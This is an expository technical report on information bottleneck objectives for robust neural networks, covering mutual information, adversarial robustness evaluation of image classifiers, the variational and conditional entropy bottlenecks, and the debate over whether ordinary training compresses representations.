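# Information bottlenecks for robust neural representations, and where in a network to place them

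## Background: layers, information and kinds of robustness

An information bottleneck is a training objective or layer that limits how much information a neural network's internal representation carries about its input, while keeping what the task needs. To classify a handwritten digit, for example, a network does not need to represent the thickness of the pen, the slant of the handwriting or the grain of the paper, but ordinary training gives it little reason to discard these details. Part of the appeal of bottlenecks is the hope that a network that has discarded such details cannot be misled by changes to them.

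### A network as a chain

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers, each of which computes its output from the output of the layer before. Write X for the input (the pixels), Y for the target (the digit that the writer meant), T_1 to T_L for the activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes on, and Ŷ for the prediction. Together they form a chain:

Y – X – T_1 – … – T_L – Ŷ

Y is on the left because the intended digit gave rise to the image, and at test time the network has access to Y only through X. This is a Markov chain, so once T_1 is known, X and Y give no further information about T_2. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, uses the same chain with a single representation. Many modern architectures also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer. The chain still holds for them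 if we count everything that crosses a given depth as one layer.

### Entropy, mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable with probabilities p(x) it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, glosses it as roughly the smallest number of yes-or-no questions that settle the value of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since "heads" is usually the right guess.

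Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose someone in the next room flips a fair coin and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The call reduces the listener's uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. This quantity, the mutual information, is symmetric in the two variables and is zero exactly when they are independent. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution p(x,y) and the product p(x)p(y). The divergence D[p‖q] = Σ p log(p/q) measures how far p is from q.

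For a bottleneck with output Z, the rate, I(X;Z), is the information Z keeps about the input X, and the relevance, I(Z;Y), is the information it keeps about the target Y. Compressing the input to a low rate does not guarantee high relevance, because the compression may discard the information about Y. For example, suppose X is the result of two fair coin flips and Y is the result of the first. A Z that copies the first coin has a rate of 1 bit and a relevance of 1 bit, which is ideal, while one that copies the second coin has the same rate but zero relevance.

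The data-processing inequality states that no processing step can add information about X or Y that its input lacked. If a second person relays the call from the next room, and also errs one time in ten, the relayed message carries about 0.32 bits about the coin instead of 0.53. In a network the same rule gives

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;T_1) ≥ … ≥ I(Y;T_L) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ),

and a similar descending series holds for information about X. Label information that one layer loses is lost to every later layer.

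As Shwartz-Ziv notes, invertible transformations leave mutual information unchanged. For example, shuffling the pixels of every digit image by the same fixed rule preserves all the information about the digit, though a person could no longer read it. Mutual information measures how much information is present, not how easily a later layer can use it. The raw pixels hold at least as much information about the label as the last hidden layer does, but they are far harder to classify from.

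### What "robust" can refer to

Robustness can mean resistance to at least six different disturbances. Random noise and corruptions, such as sensor noise, blur or fog, alter an input independently of the model. A worst-case perturbation is a small change chosen to make a particular model err, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Under distribution shift, the inputs in use differ as a group from the training inputs, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as the grass behind most photographed cows. Wrong training labels harm the network while it is learning. Finally, a hardware fault or an intruder can change the activations T_l directly, and a bottleneck upstream of layer l cannot filter out that change.

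Success against one of these is weak evidence of success against another, and the clearest example is the difference between noise and worst-case perturbations. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a single linear unit with n inputs whose weights have average size m. An adversary who can shift each input by at most ε can move the output by εmn by giving each shift the same sign as its weight. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, so if the weights are of similar size, the output typically moves by about εm√n. For a digit image of 784 pixels, this is 28 times smaller.

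Their experiments agree with the arithmetic. A network trained normally on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. The random noise result matters for bottlenecks because many of them work by injecting noise.

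Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbing the hidden layers during training, with mixed results. When activations had no upper limit, training made them very large, so a perturbation of fixed size became negligible. Anyone making a claim about perturbations inside a network therefore has to state their size relative to the activations.

### How researchers test worst-case robustness

A test first limits the size of the perturbation. The most common limit lets each pixel change by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is often 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps of brightness. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack could fool the model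 on more images.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input and takes one full step uphill:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

FGSM puts speed before strength, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and after each one pulls the image back inside the permitted range:

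xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))).

Testers usually restart PGD from several random points within the range and count the image as broken if any run succeeds.

A network's measured accuracy varies considerably with the attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, at ε = 0.3, the paper's network had 93.2% accuracy under forty steps of PGD from a single start, and 90.4% with twenty restarts.

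PGD can also fail, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced to its fixed step size and usual loss function. They proposed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and Square Attack searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. For all but one of 49 published models with deterministic predictions, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, often by more than ten percentage points. One MNIST model fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. AutoAttack then became the standard test, and by 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard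 was using it to score more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and results from adaptive attacks support reading it that way. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, though the designers of almost all of them had already run adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that this kind of test can't be automated. One of their methods, which applies directly to bottlenecks, perturbs the input until its activations at some inner layer match those of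 a chosen image from another class. Against a bottleneck, the obvious layer to match is Z.

### Gradient obfuscation and adversarial training

A model shows gradient obfuscation when its gradients do not lead an attack to errors that exist within the permitted range, so the model looks robust when it is not. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes. Numerical instability or non-differentiable steps such as rounding leave the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness at test time makes any single gradient unreliable. Very deep computation can make gradients vanish or explode. Of nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference, seven relied on gradient obfuscation, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one in part.

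Their methods are now routine. For a non-differentiable layer, the attacker runs the network forward as it is and substitutes a smooth approximation of that layer when computing the gradient. For a random layer, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.

Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms that should make a reader suspicious:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
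- attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it;
- even unlimited perturbations fail to bring accuracy to zero;
- random search turns up adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger ε does not produce more errors.

They warned that the list may not cover every case, so a model without these symptoms has passed a check and no more.

Sometimes an attack fails simply because the model's raw output scores are so large that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. This happened with one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's survey, which had 81.30% clean accuracy and kept 79.67% under their improved PGD with the standard loss, but only 40.22% under their full ensemble of attacks. Dividing the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD work again without changing any of the model's decisions.

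Tests can also underestimate the robustness of models with random components, including many models with bottlenecks. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out, for a defence that can reject inputs, that a classifier whose predictions vary from run to run will eventually misclassify an unaltered image. Counting an attack as successful after one misclassification in a long series of attempts would therefore understate the classifier's robustness. Croce and Hein averaged their scores for random models over five runs.

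The standard defence, and the natural rival to any bottleneck, is adversarial training: attack the model throughout training and teach it the right labels for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem in two layers,

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ for a permitted perturbation. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. The price is considerable. Their larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training, against 87.3% after adversarial training, and small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing beyond predicting one fixed class. Still, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) counts adversarial training among the few defences that have kept any advantage under adaptive attack, while calling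 its performance poor.

### From relevant information to discarded detail

The bottleneck idea predates this arms race. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) wanted to define which part of a signal is relevant. A transcript of speech has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so speech can be compressed enormously without losing a word. But the existing theory of lossy compression required users to specify beforehand how bad each kind of distortion is, and nobody could do this for speech. They proposed defining the relevant information in a signal X as the information it provides about a second variable Y. The speaker's voice is then irrelevant if Y is the transcript, but relevant if Y is the speaker's identity. The task is to find a short code for X that preserves as much information about Y as possible. This definition also makes grass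 relevant to the label "cow" wherever cows and grass occur together in the data.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the idea to deep networks. They treated the layers as the chain described above and proposed that each should keep as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about the layer before it. They argued that this compression helps a network generalise from limited data. With n training examples, the worst-case error in estimating the relevance grows in proportion to K/√n, where K, the effective number of distinct codes, is about 2 to the power of the rate. Each extra bit of rate doubles K, so keeping the worst-case error the same requires four times as much data.

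Discarding information can make a network more robust. If the part of the network before the bottleneck maps two inputs to the same Z, everything computed from Z is the same for both, so the difference between them cannot affect the prediction, even if an attacker chose it.

The argument holds for details that the bottleneck has actually removed, but a low rate does not show that it removes them for every input. Mutual information is an average over the inputs that normally occur, and an attacker can choose an unusual one. A bottleneck also has to keep the information that identifies the label, which is about 3.3 bits for ten equally common classes, and these are the bits an attacker wants to change.

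Discarding information early in a network and discarding it late have different drawbacks. Detail dropped in T_1 cannot affect later layers, but by the data-processing inequality, those layers also cannot recover any label information lost with it. This loss is a risk near the pixels, where the digit is still hard to distinguish from the pen stroke. Near the output, the network has largely separated the two, but a perturbation has already passed through every earlier layer and may have grown.

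## The objective and its trade-off between compression and performance

The information bottleneck objective gives every possible representation a score, which is its relevance minus a charge for its rate. Training looks for the Z that achieves

max over p(z|x) of I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z).

The search covers every encoder p(z|x), a possibly random rule for turning an input x into a code z. Both terms are averages over the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which a training set approximates in practice. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes rate. At β = 0.1, one more bit about the input is worth keeping only if it adds more than 0.1 bits about the label.

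Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019) explain in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* that the objective trades compression against performance only when the weight on rate is between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0 or below, a full copy of the input is among the best solutions. At 1 or above, no representation can score more than zero, because the data-processing inequality keeps relevance from exceeding rate, so a constant Z, which scores zero, is optimal.

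Papers differ in which term they weight by β. Tishby and colleagues minimised I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), which puts β on the relevance term, and many later papers do the same. This report puts β on the compression term, I(X;Z), so a β of 5 in their convention is a β of 0.2 here.

### The ideal of a minimal sufficient representation

A representation Z is sufficient if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning that it keeps all the information the input X has about the label Y. The raw input is trivially sufficient. A minimal sufficient representation is a sufficient one with the lowest possible rate.

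Such a representation would be attractive because of what it does to nuisances. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues define a nuisance as a variable that affects X but is independent of Y. Pen thickness is one, if people write all ten digits with the same mix of pens. What Z holds about the label and what it holds about an independent nuisance N both have to fit within its rate, so

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

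Lowering the rate while holding the relevance fixed therefore tightens the limit on how much information the representation can carry about any nuisance, even one that nobody listed beforehand. The review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) covers the same link between minimality and invariance to nuisances.

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, gives the ideal in its strictest form, the "Minimum Necessary Information" point, where

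I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y).

Here the limit on nuisances is zero. A representation can reach this point if the input determines the label, but usually can't if the labels are noisy. Fischer notes that common image datasets give each distinct image a single label, so a powerful enough model can come very close. He hypothesizes that information beyond this point contributes to adversarial vulnerability. His reasoning is that a model at this point gives each feature only as much weight as its predictive value warrants, so an attacker has to change a weak feature by more to exploit it. Fischer offers this as an intuition to test by experiment, not a proof.

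### The curve of best relevance at each rate

The best relevance available at a rate of r or less is

F(r) = max I(Z;Y) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ r.

Plotting this against r gives the information bottleneck curve, which starts at the origin and never decreases. The curve never rises above the diagonal, because relevance cannot exceed rate, or above the horizontal line at I(X;Y).

The curve is concave, so each extra bit of rate adds at most as much relevance as the one before. It is concave because any two encoders can be combined into a third that tosses a coin, possibly biased, to choose between them and records the result in Z. The third encoder's rate and relevance are weighted averages of theirs, so every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable.

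Representations with equal scores lie on a straight line of slope β. The best representation lies on the highest such line that still touches the curve, at the point where the curve's slope is β. Increasing β moves this point left, towards lower rates. If the curve has no straight segments, varying β from 0 to 1 traces its whole rising part. For images, nobody can compute these quantities exactly, so networks optimise approximations of them.

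### An example with four bits

Let X be four independent fair bits, and let Y be the first of them, flipped with probability 0.1. The other three bits are independent of Y. The flip leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Y once X is known, so I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The table gives the scores of four encoders at three trade-off weights.

| What Z keeps | Rate (bits) | Relevance (bits) | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.55 | Score at β = 0.7 |
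|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four bits | 4 | 0.531 | 0.131 | −1.669 | −2.269 |
| The first bit | 1 | 0.531 | **0.431** | −0.019 | −0.169 |
| The first bit, with 20% added noise | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.145 | **0.020** | −0.021 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

In the third row, the encoder flips the first bit with probability 0.2 before passing it on. Z then matches Y when neither flip happens or both do, which has probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

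At β = 0.1, keeping only the first bit gives the best value of the objective. Its rate is a quarter of the full copy's, with no loss of relevance. It is also the minimal sufficient representation. Its rate of 1 bit is still above the 0.531 bits of Fischer's ideal point, which is unreachable here because of the label noise.

At β = 0.55, a clean copy of the first bit adds 0.531 to the score but carries a penalty of 0.55, and the noisy copy scores higher. Compression now reduces performance, since the best guess at Y from Z is right 74% of the time, down from 90%. The copy with 20% noise is the best of the four options, though one with about 10% noise would score higher, at 0.028.

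At β = 0.7, every encoder that keeps anything has a negative score, and keeping nothing wins.

The representation in the second row already contains no irrelevant detail. Compressing it further removes only information about the label, so in this example we have no reason to expect a higher β to make the representation less sensitive to the three irrelevant bits.

### Why too large a β makes learning nothing the best solution

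A constant Z scores zero for every β. A representation scores above zero only if its ratio of relevance to rate is greater than β. In the example, this ratio is 0.13 for all four bits, 0.53 for the first bit and 0.62 for the noisy copy. It keeps rising as the encoder adds noise, and approaches 0.64, the slope of the curve at the origin, as the rate goes to zero. Because the curve is concave, no representation has a higher ratio than this slope. When β is above 0.64, any representation with a positive rate therefore scores below zero, and even a perfect optimiser would choose a Z that carries no information about the input.

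Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, showed how to estimate this threshold from the data. For two equally common classes that do not overlap, with a fraction ρ of the labels flipped at random, their formula reduces to (1 − 2ρ)², which gives 0.64 for the four-bit example. Noisier labels lower the threshold, so the collapse comes earlier. With 40% of the labels flipped, the threshold is only 0.04.

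Wu and colleagues observed this jump in networks trained on the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, with 20% of the labels flipped. They trained the networks at different values of β using the variational information bottleneck, a trainable approximation of the objective. Accuracy on the true labels was no better than guessing when β was above about 0.31, and rose sharply just below that value. The formula predicts a threshold of 0.36. Networks with 128 units per hidden layer fell to chance accuracy at a lower β than networks with 512. Their explanation is that a network too small to separate the classes behaves like one trained on noisier labels.

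When the weight on compression is just below the threshold, what the network learns depends on the easiest part of the data. Wu and colleagues show that the threshold depends on a "conspicuous subset" of examples, which is large, has confident labels and belongs to a class that is rare in the rest of the data. In the full MNIST set, this subset consists mostly of ones. They suggest that a dataset can have several thresholds, with harder classes becoming learnable only as the weight on compression falls further. A network trained just below the first threshold may therefore retain only one easy distinction.

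### When the input fixes the label

If the label in the four-bit example is never flipped, Y is the first bit. Each bit of rate can then add a full bit of relevance until Z holds the whole label. The curve rises along the diagonal to a corner where rate and relevance both equal H(Y), here 1 bit, and then stays flat. In *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) showed that this shape undermines the usual way of choosing a level of compression.

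The proof takes one line. Since I(X;Z) ≥ I(Z;Y),

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y),

and a Z that copies the label reaches this bound. The corner is therefore the best solution for every β strictly between 0 and 1, and a price of 0.9 asks for no more compression than a price of 0.1. At exactly β = 1, all the points on the rise tie, and at β = 0 all the points on the flat part do. Sweeping β does not trace the curve.

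This case is common because most training sets contain each image once, with one label. The label is then a function of the image within that set, even if people would disagree about some of the pictures. The sweep still fails when there are a few exceptions. Kolchinsky and colleagues bound how far the best solution can move from the corner when the labels nearly follow a fixed rule. For ten equally common classes with 1% of labels breaking the rule, the best rate at β = 0.5 must be within about 1.3 bits of the corner's 3.3 bits, and this margin shrinks towards zero as the exceptions get rarer.

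They tested the prediction on MNIST with a noisy bottleneck of only two units, small enough to plot. At each β they trained 20 networks and kept the one with the best score. The sweep found three solutions:

- with β = 0, full relevance and a rate of about 8 nats, with no compression;
- with any small positive β, the corner, where rate and relevance are both about 2.3 nats and each digit has its own tight cluster;
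- above β of about 0.45, total collapse.

In theory, the collapse should happen at β = 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the difference to practical details such as imperfect optimisation and errors in estimating the rate. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, MNIST images with flipped labels still had one label each, so a network able to memorise them all should not have collapsed until β = 1 either. Their figure of 0.31 probably reflects both approximation error and the network's failure to memorise which labels were wrong. A threshold calculated from the data is therefore a guide to where collapse will happen, and the real threshold may be lower.

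The corner may be exactly what a designer wants, since it is the most compression available without losing any information about the label. In that case the objective's indifference to β is convenient. For anyone who wants to compress further, or to compare robustness at several rates, Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the rate:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)².

Squaring the rate makes the penalty on each additional bit grow with the number of bits already kept. The best solution is the point where the slope of the curve equals 2β times the rate, and this point is unique even if part of the curve is straight. With the noiseless one-bit label, the best rate is 1/(2β) bits once β exceeds 0.5, so β = 1 gives half a bit and β = 2 gives a quarter. On MNIST, the squared version produced 10 clusters at β = 0.05, 6 at 0.2, 3 at 0.5 and 1 at 2. The theory does not predict the collapse to a single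 cluster, because the squared penalty becomes negligible near zero rate and keeping a little information always improves the objective.

Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues extended the remedy to a family of penalties that grow increasingly steeply with the rate. They also give the exact β for any desired rate when the shape of the information bottleneck curve is known, as it is for deterministic labels, so one training run can replace a sweep over β.

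Neither remedy determines which representation the network learns at a given rate. For example, an encoder can output the correct label with probability α and a fixed value otherwise. Varying α from 0 to 1 covers the whole rise of the curve, and each of these encoders is optimal for its rate even though it discards the input at random. With label noise, random erasure is no longer optimal in the four-bit example. Erasing the first bit 72% of the time gives the same rate as the encoder with 20% noise, 0.278 bits, but a relevance of 0.148 bits instead of 0.173. Without label noise, both encoders have a relevance of 0.278 bits.

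The networks in the MNIST experiment could not represent random forgetting of this kind, but the clusters they learned were arbitrary in another way, because the grouping of digits varied between runs at β = 0.5. One run put the ones in one cluster, the sevens in another and the other eight digits in the third.

Deterministic labels also limit how much the layers of one network can differ. If a network classifies every training image correctly, every layer must contain all the information about the label, because later layers cannot restore what an earlier one has lost. On the training data, the layers can therefore differ in rate but not in relevance. Kolchinsky and colleagues raise this as an objection to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 proposal that later layers give up some relevance in return for compression. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had demonstrated this trade-off on an artificial task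 with noisy labels.

### What the objective does not say

The objective contains no notion of distance between inputs. This is clearest in the equation that Tishby and colleagues derived for the optimal encoder, which with β on the rate is

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) · exp(−D[p(y|x)‖p(y|z)] / β).

An input x is likely to receive the code z if the label probabilities given x are similar to those given z, regardless of what x looks like. In the four-bit example, 0000 and 0111 differ in three positions, but the optimal encoder treats them identically because Y = 0 is the likely label for both. It separates 0000 from 1000, which differ in one position. Wu and colleagues prove that invertible recodings of the input don't change the collapse threshold either. The objective does not include ε, the distance that limits an adversarial perturbation.

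Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, show that a robust network and a fragile one can have the same score on the information bottleneck objective. They compare two networks that give identical outputs for every input in the data, so their rates and relevances are also identical. But one network has sharp transitions in regions without data, where a little noise can push an input across a transition and change the output. They conclude that the objective doesn't capture robustness or whether a representation is simple enough for the output layer to use, and that both are separate goals from sufficiency and compression. Adding noise inside the network partly helps, because it makes nearby codes easy to confuse, and the relevance term then rewards keeping the classes apart.

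The objective also does not account for similarity between classes. Kolchinsky and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. If a bottleneck has to merge classes of equal size, the objective does not favor merging border collies with golden retrievers over merging them with teapots.

The objective also counts every feature that predicts Y in the training data as relevant, even a spurious one like the grass behind the cows, so no amount of compression is guaranteed to remove it. Suppose the second of the four bits copied the first throughout training. An encoder that kept only the second bit would have the same rate and relevance as one that kept only the first, and so the same score at every β. If the copying stopped once the network was in use, the encoder that kept the first bit would work as before, but the other would do no better than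 chance.

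## How a bottleneck is built into a network

Nobody can calculate the rate or the relevance exactly for images, because the rate depends on p(z), the distribution of codes over all possible inputs, and the relevance depends on p(y|z), the true label probabilities for each code. Practical methods replace one or both with something a network can calculate, and the replacement often restricts something other than the rate.

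### The variational information bottleneck, step by step

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, split a network into an encoder and a decoder with a random code between them. For a training image x with label y, the variational information bottleneck (VIB) works as follows:

1. The encoder outputs K means μ and K standard deviations σ.
2. The network draws K random numbers ε from a standard normal distribution and computes the code z = μ + σε.
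3. The decoder turns z into class probabilities q(y|z).
4. The loss is −log q(y|z) + β D[p(z|x)‖r(z)], where r(z) is a fixed distribution called the prior, here K independent standard normals.

Step 2 is known as the reparameterisation trick. Training requires computing how a small change in the encoder's weights would change z, and drawing z directly at random provides no way to do this. Writing z as μ + σε puts all the randomness in ε, which does not depend on the weights, so ordinary backpropagation works.

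The first term of the loss is the usual cross-entropy, and it bounds the relevance. Relevance is H(Y) − H(Y|Z), and H(Y|Z) is the average of −log p(y|z). The decoder's q is only an approximation of p, which adds a divergence:

E[−log q(y|z)] = H(Y|Z) + E[D[p(y|z)‖q(y|z)]].

A divergence is never negative, so

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log q(y|z)].

The second term bounds the rate. The rate is the average divergence of p(z|x) from p(z), and replacing the unknown p(z) with the prior also adds a divergence:

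E[D[p(z|x)‖r(z)]] = I(X;Z) + D[p(z)‖r(z)] ≥ I(X;Z).

Together, the two bounds give

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≥ H(Y) − E[loss].

H(Y) is fixed by the data, so reducing the loss raises a lower bound on the objective.

For one unit of the code, the divergence from a standard normal prior is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

For a unit with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) ≈ 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. A unit with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the loss and carries no information about the image. When the standard deviation is already small, halving it adds about one bit to the penalty. Large means also raise the penalty, which discourages the network from making its activations so large that the noise becomes negligible. Networks did this when Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed their hidden layers.

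The penalty is an upper bound on the rate, and it can be far above the rate itself. If the unit had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for every image, its code would carry no information about the image. The penalty would still be 0.82 nats, all of it from the mismatch between p(z) and r(z).

### Error and rate on MNIST

Alemi and colleagues tested VIB on MNIST with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a code of 256 units and a single-layer decoder. At β = 0.001, the test error was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network and 1.34% for one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units. A network trained with a penalty on overconfident predictions had an error of 1.36% in their runs but 1.17% in the paper that proposed the penalty, so VIB's advantage in accuracy is small.

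At very small values of β, the encoder reduced its standard deviations almost to zero and the network overfitted, with a higher error on the test images than on the training images. Test error was lowest with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the bound on the rate was between about 10 and 100 bits. Above roughly 0.01, the error rose sharply, which Alemi and colleagues attribute to the rate falling below the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits.

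This collapse came at a far smaller β than the 0.45 that Kolchinsky and colleagues observed. The architecture matters a great deal. When Alemi and colleagues reduced the code to two units, the network still predicted well at β = 0.1. Readers can therefore infer little from β about how much a network compresses unless they also know the rate.

The best networks kept 10 to 100 bits, although specifying the label takes only 3.3. Part of the excess may come from looseness in the bound, and the rest is detail about the image beyond its label. The VIB penalty does not distinguish between the two.

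### The conditional entropy bottleneck

The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), which Fischer proposed after co-writing the VIB paper, penalises only the detail that the label does not account for. The code depends on the label only through the image, so the rate splits exactly into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

The first part is the relevance. The second is the information that Z gives about the image to someone who already knows the label, such as the thickness of the pen. The standard objective both rewards and penalises the relevance, since it appears in both terms. Collecting the terms and dividing by 1 − β gives the CEB objective for β between 0 and 1:

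maximise I(Z;Y) − [β/(1 − β)] I(X;Z|Y).

This objective's exact solutions are the same as those of the standard objective. Fischer instead puts a weight γ on the relevance term, where γ = 1/β − 1. He argues for γ = 1 when the image determines the label, which corresponds to β = 0.5 here.

In practice, CEB differs from VIB in its approximation, which replaces VIB's single fixed prior with a learned distribution for each class, b(z|y), which Fischer calls the backward encoder. The penalty becomes D[p(z|x)‖b(z|y)], and its average is an upper bound on I(X;Z|Y) by the same argument as before.

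The unit in the earlier example had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If all the sevens have this code, and b(z|7) has learned the same mean and standard deviation, the CEB penalty for a seven is zero, compared with 0.82 nats under VIB. VIB pulls the codes of all the digits towards the same point and relies on the cross-entropy to keep them apart. CEB pulls each image's code towards the centre of its own class, so it penalises differences among the sevens but not the distance between the sevens and the ones. The penalty depends on the label but is calculated only during training, so the network can classify new images without labels.

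The CEB penalty is also easier to interpret. A VIB penalty of 10 bits could come from a good or a poor representation, depending on how loose the bound is. A CEB penalty of zero means that Z contains no information about the image beyond the label. If the classifier is also optimal, the representation has reached Fischer's Minimum Necessary Information point. The section on bottlenecks near the output covers tests of both methods against adversarial attacks.

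### Why the code needs noise or discrete values

Without noise, the rate that VIB and CEB are meant to limit is usually infinite. Amjad and Geiger proved this for deterministic networks whose inputs have a continuous distribution. Their theorem covers sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU activations, layers of any width, and almost every choice of weights.

An exact real-valued activation can carry unlimited information about the input, because it has infinitely many digits and each can carry some. Suppose a unit's activation has a standard normal distribution, and the network adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The noisy activation then carries ½ log₂(1 + 1/s²) bits about the input, which is 3.3 bits at s = 0.1 and 6.6 bits at s = 0.01. This amount grows without limit as s approaches zero.

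The rate is finite on a finite training set. If every image produces a different activation pattern, the layer identifies the image exactly, and the rate is the logarithm of the number of images, which is 15.9 bits for MNIST's 60,000 training images. A small change to the weights doesn't change the rate unless it makes two patterns coincide exactly, so the gradient of the rate is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. Layers of ordinary ReLU units, which output exactly zero for negative inputs, can have a finite rate even with continuous inputs, but then the rate is often flat with respect to the weights too.

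Amjad and Geiger discuss four remedies:

- adding noise to the representation, which makes the rate finite;
- measuring information only after the network has chosen a class, which caps the rate at the logarithm of the number of classes but does not favour robust networks over fragile ones;
- treating the network's output scores as the probabilities of a random choice of class, which restores a useful gradient;
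- replacing mutual information with a better-behaved quantity, for example one calculated from rounded activations.

They argue that networks trained with information bottleneck methods must succeed because of these modifications, since the original objective fails without them. If so, the noise in VIB may contribute more to its success than the information theory that motivated it.

One result from Alemi and colleagues fits this interpretation. They attacked their trained VIB networks with the noise on and with every standard deviation set to zero, and found no noticeable difference. Turning off the noise removes the formal limit on the rate, so any remaining resistance probably came from the way training with noise had spaced out the codes.

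### Whether ordinary training compresses by itself

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that networks compress their inputs even without an explicit penalty. They reported that training first fits the labels quickly and then, in a much longer second phase, reduces the information that each layer keeps about the input. They attributed the second phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. If this were generally true, every trained network would already contain a bottleneck, and an explicit penalty would only strengthen it.

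They had estimated mutual information by sorting activations into bins and counting how often each bin was occupied. Saxe and co-authors (2018) repeated the analysis with other networks and traced the compression mainly to the tanh activation function. As the weights grow, tanh pushes activations towards −1 and 1, where they fall into the same few bins. Networks with ReLU activations generally showed no compression phase, and some of them generalised just as well. Compression also appeared when training used the whole dataset at each step, which removes the randomness thought to cause it.

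The infinite-information problem casts doubt on the original measurements. In a deterministic network with continuous activations, the true rate is infinite before and after training, so it cannot fall. Amjad and Geiger conclude that an estimate in this setting reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the true rate. They also cite a measurement by Saxe and co-authors in which the rate on a finite dataset stayed at the logarithm of the number of examples throughout training.

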